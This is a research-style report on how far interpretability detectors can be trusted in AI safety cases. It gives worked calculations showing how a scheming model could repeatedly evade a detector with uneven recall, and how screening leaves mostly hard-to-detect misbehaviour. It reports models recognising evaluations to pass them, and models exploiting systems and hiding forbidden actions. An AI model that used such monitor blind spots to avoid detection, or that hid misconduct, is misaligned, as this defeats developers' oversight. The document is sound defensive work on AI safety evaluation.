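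There is less evidence that reconstruction error can predict failure on individual images. On most datasets, almost every image or almost none fell within the error limit, so the limit worked mainly as a test for unfamiliar datasets. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, is more informative about individual images because the share of images steered varied with the limit.

| Share of EuroSAT images steered | Accuracy |
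|---|---|
| 0% | 31.61 |
| 54% | 30.39 |
| 63% | 31.39 |
| 86% | 31.57 |
| 92% | 31.65 |
| 100% | 30.76 |

Low error did not identify the images that were safe to steer. Under the strictest limit, steering only the 54% of images with the lowest error reduced accuracy by 1.2 points, more than steering all the images did.

Differences of about a point may not be dependable in this experiment, though. On Tiny-ImageNet, the loosest limit steered 99.34% of images and accuracy was 58.64%, compared with 59.73% when every image was steered. Steering the remaining 0.66% of images cannot change accuracy by 1.09 points, so something else must have differed between the two runs. The 6-point losses on Aircraft and SUN are too large for this discrepancy to matter. All these results concern image classification, so language models would need to be tested separately.

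### Agreement between circuits and between descriptions

Wu, Tonin and Cevher propose using the overlap between circuits for different templates, or wordings, of a task as a proxy for confidence in an intervention. This involves finding a circuit for each known template and calculating the Jaccard index for every pair. If all the circuits are similar, changing the shared components should have a similar effect on an untried wording, but if they differ, the effect is hard to predict.

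The average overlap can hide a template whose circuit differs from the rest. Suppose that, of five templates, four have circuits that overlap with each other by 0.8, and the fifth has a circuit that shares no edges with the others. Six of the ten pairs then score 0.8 and four score 0, for an average of 0.48. The average would be the same if every pair overlapped by 0.48. But when one template is the exception, an intervention may work well on wordings like the first four and not at all on wordings like the fifth, so the full grid of overlaps is more useful than its mean.

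Overlap between templates also needs a baseline, such as the overlap between unrelated tasks. Wu, Tonin and Cevher examined models trained to use few non-zero weights, in the hope that this would merge the circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates did rise as the weights became sparser, but overlap between circuits for different tasks rose to a similar level, so the models may only have been reusing the same components for everything. An overlap of 0.5 between templates is much stronger evidence of a shared circuit if unrelated tasks overlap by 0.1 than if they also overlap by 0.5.

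Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest the proxy but do not test whether it predicts the success of interventions. The closest evidence is discouraging, since Rai and colleagues found that overlap was a poor guide to which circuits transferred between variants of a task. A more direct check, which needs no proxy, is to leave out one template at a time, find a circuit on the rest, and measure its faithfulness on the one left out. The average over the left-out templates estimates faithfulness on a new wording, provided that wording resembles the known ones.

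Agreement can also mislead when several language models independently describe an SAE feature, because they usually see the same example texts and can share a mistake. If every example of a feature happens to come from a news report about banks, the models may all write "banking" for a feature that responds to news reports in general. Giving each model different examples helps but does not remove the problem. Van der Ben and colleagues found that separate draws of examples can lead to nearly identical descriptions with very different scores.

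### Accuracy as a predictor

Gan, Zikry and Allen found no link on tabular data between a model's accuracy and whether an interpretation of it holds up, though people often treat high accuracy as a sign that it will. If two features carry the same information, for example, a model can predict equally well from either, so a small change in the training data can switch the explanation from one to the other without affecting accuracy.

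A probe's accuracy on the kind of data it was trained on doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on other kinds either. In Llama-3.3-70B, Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on each of six datasets. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.983 on the kind of data they were trained on, but 0.732 on the other datasets, and 6 of the 30 transfer scores were below chance. When nearly every probe is close to perfect on its own kind of data, those scores barely help distinguish the probes that will transfer from those that won't. A low score is still a good reason to reject a probe, but a high one only makes it worth testing on a different kind of lie.

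## What the spread means for a safety case

A developer who knows how reliable a detector is, and roughly where it may fail, still has to decide whether a model is safe enough to use. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that other people can check them. Spread matters most when the developer uses test results on other models to support a claim about the model that will run.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

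*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "this model will not sabotage the company's code". Evidence is something readers can trust as fact, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. "The probe caught 90% of sabotage in tests" is evidence, but it supports the claim only if the argument gives a reason to expect similar results from the probe on this model in deployment.

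Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted arguments for an AI system's safety into four types. Developers can argue that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (inability), that it could not do so with certain safeguards in place (control), that it will behave well even though it could do great harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference). Developers would need to rely more on trustworthiness and deference arguments as AI grows more powerful.

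Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, worked out arguments about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They split the risk into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

Multiplying made-up values of 50%, 4% and 10% gives a risk of 0.2%. Tests that show a lack of ability can lower the chance that the model can scheme or do harm. Safeguards lower the chance of harm, and evidence about the model's goals lowers the chance that it will scheme. Balesni and colleagues thought evidence about goals could only supplement a case based mainly on inability or control, because researchers did not agree on how to make a strong argument from it.

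Interpretability enters mainly through that evidence about goals, in a chain of reasoning like this:

1. Evaluators put the model in honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, such as an apparent chance to copy its own weights to an outside server.
2. The model turns the opportunities down.
3. It might have done so because it suspected a test or thought the risk of discovery too high, so the evaluators need evidence that it was not faking.
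4. If the model can only plan by writing its reasoning out, they can read the text. If it can plan silently, they need something like a probe on its activations.
5. Researchers show that the probe detects faking in model organisms.
6. The probe stays silent on the new model, and the developer concludes that the model was not faking.

The conclusion holds only if the probe works on the new model as it did on the model organisms. In a design that Balesni and colleagues called speculative, the probe would also have to generalize from descriptions of scheming to a model that is itself scheming. They would build it from descriptions of people or AIs scheming and of the same characters being honest. They could not just compare a model's activations before and after training it to scheme, because the comparison would not isolate scheming if the model was already scheming.

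Inability and control arguments can depend on the same assumption. A developer might use a probe to show that a model did not deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities, or to halt a session when the model seems about to misbehave.

Newer templates still leave open how to justify the assumption. Lee, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and listed about 40 as clear examples of evidence from behavioural tests, but only six as examples of evidence from a model's internal mechanisms. Many of the safety cases they reviewed did not state how independent, broad or recent their evidence was.

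In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the more basic objection that AI safety cases rest too much on a developer's failure to find problems in a finished model. They come from safety engineering, where an aircraft counts as safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and test flights without a crash would not be enough. They also want developers to document the remaining risks and name someone who accepts them. For an interpretability method, that would mean listing the cells where it does badly instead of averaging them with the rest.

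Developers have to simplify in every safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, ask them to identify each simplification and show that it is true enough for the decision at hand. The claim that a detector catches 90% of misconduct is one such simplification, and whether it is true enough depends on how the misconduct would happen.

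### Two detectors that both catch 90%

Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of misconduct. An even detector catches 90% of each kind. An uneven detector catches 99% of each of nine kinds and 9% of the tenth. Its average is also 90%, since (9 × 0.99 + 0.09) / 10 = 0.90.

Now suppose a model has one bad habit and attempts the same kind of misconduct n times. If kind k has probability pₖ and the detector catches a share rₖ of it, and if misses within a kind are independent, then

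P(missing all n attempts) = Σₖ pₖ(1 − rₖ)ⁿ

The even detector misses five out of five attempts with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The uneven detector misses all five with probability 0.9 × 0.01⁵ + 0.1 × 0.91⁵, or about 6%.

| Attempts, all of one kind | Even detector misses all | Uneven detector misses all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 6.2% |
| 20 | practically 0% | 1.5% |

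The detectors differ because all five attempts are of the same kind. If the model picked a kind at random for every attempt, each detector would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing all five. The even detector has the same weakness if its misses are not independent. For example, it might catch 90% of each kind because it always misses one wording in ten. A model that reused one wording for all five attempts would then have a 10% chance of escaping detection every time.

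This calculation applies to a developer who needs to catch the model only once to learn of the habit and stop using the model. If a single missed attempt does the damage, the uneven detector does better. The chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 41% for the even detector (1 − 0.9⁵) and 14% for the uneven one (0.9 × (1 − 0.99⁵) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.09⁵)). A safety case has to state which of the two situations it covers, because that determines which detector is better.

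All these figures assume that the ten kinds are equally likely. The table shows how the uneven detector's figures change as the kind it detects badly becomes more likely. The even detector's figures stay at 90%, 0.001% and 41%.

| Chance that the habit is the badly detected kind | Average share caught | Misses all five | Misses at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 10% | 90% | 6% | 14% |
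| 50% | 54% | 31% | 52% |
| 100% | 9% | 62% | practically 100% |

Where one miss does the damage, the uneven detector is the better choice only while that chance is below about 38%.

Even without an attacker, the badly detected kind of misbehavior can become the most common. Suppose a developer tests many candidate models, each of which makes one attempt, and discards any that the uneven detector flags. Of the misbehaving candidates, 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% have a well-detected habit and pass, while 0.1 × 0.91 = 9.1% have the badly detected habit and pass. The badly detected habit therefore accounts for 91% of the misbehaving models that remain. If the developer then monitors one of these models with the same detector, it will catch only 0.09 × 0.99 + 0.91 × 0.09, or 17%, of attempts. Screening with the even detector would leave the mix of kinds unchanged, and that detector would still catch 90%.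 After a developer uses a detector to select or retrain models, its original average therefore no longer applies to later monitoring.

### What a clean record proves

A developer may reply that the detector has passed every test so far. Suppose it worked on n behaviours drawn at random from all the behaviours of concern. If it fails on a share f of them, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

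f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector succeeds on all 14 behaviours tested, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/14), or about 19%. A detector that fails on one behaviour in ten would get through 14 draws without a failure 23% of the time.

| Behaviours tested, with no failures | Share that could still fail (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
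| 299 | 1% |

A single failure among the 14 behaviours raises the upper confidence limit on the failure rate to about 30%. More runs on the same 14 behaviours make each result more certain but don't increase the sample size. The limit is also valid only if the behaviours were drawn at random, and benchmark behaviours are not.

Even a long record may be weak evidence about the next model, because that model doesn't come from the same population as the models tested. The tested models are often copies of a few base models with habits that researchers instilled on purpose, and in *AuditBench* the method of instilling them was enough to change which tools helped. A new model may have a different architecture, more training or more ability to plan without writing, and its faults will have arisen as unintended side effects. Updates can matter too, as the jump in false alarms from Shire and Kim's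 probe showed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues accept arguments from similarity as a way to start a safety case before there is enough direct evidence, but point out that these arguments weaken as systems diverge. The warning signs of failure that researchers have tried are not dependable enough to make up for the missing evidence.

A new model could also misbehave too rarely for tests to show it. Balesni and colleagues describe a model that misbehaves at only one good opportunity in 10,000. The chance that it misbehaves at all in 1,000 honeypots is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or under 10%. In a million real opportunities, it would misbehave about 100 times. No detector can flag misconduct that does not occur during the test, so for this threat the safety case has to rest on monitoring after release, where the relevant measure is the detector's recall on the kind of misconduct the model commits.

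### How much weight the laboratories give it

The best-known use of white-box evidence in a release decision concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

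The 8% does not measure how often the model would misbehave in real use. Steering vectors can fail on individual inputs. If this one worked on only two thirds of the tests, and the model passed the others by recognising them, the rate with full suppression would be 8 / (2/3), or 12%. Steering can also disrupt a model and cause some misconduct by itself, and a comparison with random vectors of the same length can help measure this effect. Though imprecise, the result gave the developer good reason to stop treating 0% as evidence of alignment.

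Lindsey said in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how a model works, which has proved difficult. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Work on tools that translate activations into text has progressed further, and these tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

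Lindsey gives two reasons for wanting such tools now. The first is that written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what models are doing, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The second is that Claude and other models have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what caused this behaviour. Spread matters less for an investigation than for a monitor, because investigators already know an incident occurred and can check one tool's output against other evidence.

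Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change earlier. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving safety problems directly, with experiments to measure progress. Both companies also use probes against misuse. None of this is a claim that interpretability can show a model to be safe.

### One layer, the main line, or no weight at all

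Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 essay that interpretability should be treated as one layer among several. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes him as hopeful that it can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". His reasons are that current tools make errors and that proving the absence of deception is very hard, because researchers may always have missed something. He expects no current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but thinks interpretability is worth investing in if it helps with the systems that come before it.

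A calculation supports his distinction between finding misalignment and failing to find it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of scheming, and a probe checks it once with a false positive rate of 1%.

| Probe's recall on this model | Chance of scheming after an alarm | Chance of scheming after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 9% | 50% | 9.3% |

Even if the probe works badly on this model, an alarm raises the chance of scheming from 10% to 50%, which is more than enough to justify an investigation. Silence lowers it only to 9.3%. A developer who does not know which row applies can therefore act on alarms but should treat silence as weak evidence against scheming. This depends on a low false positive rate. If the rate rose to 15% on the new model, an alarm would no longer be strong evidence of scheming.

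One can also argue that interpretability should eventually become the main line of assurance. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a framework for safety cases about models that manipulate people, explains why other arguments may stop working. Inability arguments fail once a model has the dangerous ability. Control arguments assume that a red team playing the part of the misaligned model can find attacks at least as good as the model's own, which is hard to defend once the model is about as capable as human experts. Developers would then have to argue that the model is trustworthy. But a scheming model can behave well in every test and may not write down its real reasons, so the only evidence left might come from its activations.

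This argument establishes a need for interpretability but does not make any method more reliable. It also implies that developers would most need interpretability for the models least like those on which researchers have tested it.

Others would give interpretability no weight. Researchers in AI control, who look for safeguards that hold even against a model trying to defeat them, usually plan as if nobody could read a model's internal reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. The spread between target models further supports this position.

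It is sensible for a developer to plan without interpretability when deciding how strong the other safeguards have to be. Ignoring its results would be a mistake, since the developer of Sonnet 4.5 would then have kept the 0% figure. For now the evidence favours the layered view with one restriction. A white-box alarm can be a reason to hold a model back, but the absence of one should not be a reason to remove another safeguard unless the developer has measured the method's recall on that model for the misconduct in question.

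### When a second method helps

Adding layers is only worthwhile if they fail in different places. Suppose an alarm from either of two methods is enough, and the methods miss shares m₁ and m₂ of attempts. The share that gets past both is

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 10%, both miss 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1.

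Spread can create this correlation even if the detectors' misses are independent within each kind of misconduct. The table pairs the detectors from the earlier example, each of which misses 10% on its own.

| Pair | Attempts that get past both |
|---|---|
| Two even detectors | 1% |
| Two uneven detectors with different weak kinds | 0.2% |
| Two uneven detectors with the same weak kind | 8.3% |

When the reliability of two detectors varies across kinds of cases, using them together works best if they are weak on different kinds and worst if they are weak on the same ones. Their average reliability doesn't show whether their weaknesses overlap, so a developer has to compare the detectors on each kind of case.

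In an invented example from Balesni and colleagues, a red team finds 1,000 varied inputs that all evade a probe. The developer adds more probes, whose directions are at right angles to each other and to the original probe's, and a monitor that reads the model's text. The red team can no longer find an input that evades all of these checks, and a judge approves the model for use.

The text monitor is a sensible addition because it uses a different source of information. Right angles between probes are a weaker safeguard because they don't account for how much the activations vary along each dimension, which is also why the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to how probes transfer. With two uncorrelated dimensions whose variances are 100 and 1, probes with weights (1, 3) and (3, −1) are at right angles, yet their scores have a correlation of (300 − 3) / (√109 × √901), or 0.95. Such probes would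 probably miss many of the same cases, as would probes that share a misleading cue. Every method for detecting a belief will also miss it in contexts where the model does not hold it.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues describe a barrier argument, which infers safety from several independent safeguards. This argument needs separate evidence that the safeguards are independent. For two methods, the simplest test is to run both on the same attempts and count the joint misses for each kind of attempt. If each method misses 10 of 100 attempts, independence predicts about one joint miss. Seven joint misses would mean that the second method catches only three of the ten attempts that the first missed.

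Adding methods also produces more false alarms. Two methods that each flag 1% of harmless cases can together flag up to 2%, so a fair test compares the pair with the better method alone at a 2% false positive rate.

### What a reviewer should ask

Outside reviewers can find problems that a developer has missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that a review of Google DeepMind's published case raised new concerns serious enough to affect what the case covers. A reviewer of a case that uses interpretability could put these questions to the developer:

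1. Does the conclusion still hold without the interpretability result? If so, the method's weaknesses matter little. If not, the answers to the other questions have to be good.
2. Would one missed attempt cause the harm, or would the developer have several chances to catch the model? The same detector can look good in one situation and poor in the other.
3. What is the recall for each kind of misconduct, at the threshold the operator will really use?
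4. How did the developer choose the kinds it tested, and which obvious ones are missing?
5. Did anyone use the detector to train or select the model? If so, the remaining misconduct may be mostly of the kinds it misses.
6. Which results come from this version of the model, and which from its relatives?
7. How often do the layers miss the same attempts, kind by kind?
8. Does the monitor run everywhere the model does, and can the developer trust it? monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, want independent evaluators inside AI companies to test claims about coverage, detection and trust. Trust is a live issue because companies often build monitors from their own internal models, which may share the faults of the model they watch.
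9. What event would make the case invalid, such as an update to the model or access to a new tool, and who would notice it?

Many users of a model could not answer these questions themselves. Barrett and colleagues found that a company building on a frontier model would benefit from a safety case for that model, but that developers do not currently provide one. Such a company has to test the model in its own setting or rely on safeguards it controls.

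Examining how much a method's reliability varies often leads to a narrower safety claim. "Our interpretability tools show that the model is not deceptive" covers every kind of deception, in every setting, for as long as the model exists. A narrower claim, invented here as an example, might read: "Until 1 March, while version 3.1 edits the billing code, the probe will flag at least 80% of the steps in each of nine listed kinds of sabotage and at most 1% of harmless steps. We do not rely on the probe for changes to the tests, which two engineers review by hand."

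The developer can check this claim because it sets a minimum for each kind of sabotage instead of an average. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 80% on all nine kinds together, the developer could run 100 independent attempts of each kind and require the probe to catch at least 91 of each 100. The claim doesn't cover unlisted kinds, so the developer has to show that other safeguards would contain them. The attempts would also have to come from copies of version 3.1 told or trained to commit sabotage, so the developer would still be assuming that the probe responds similarly when the model commits sabotage on its own.
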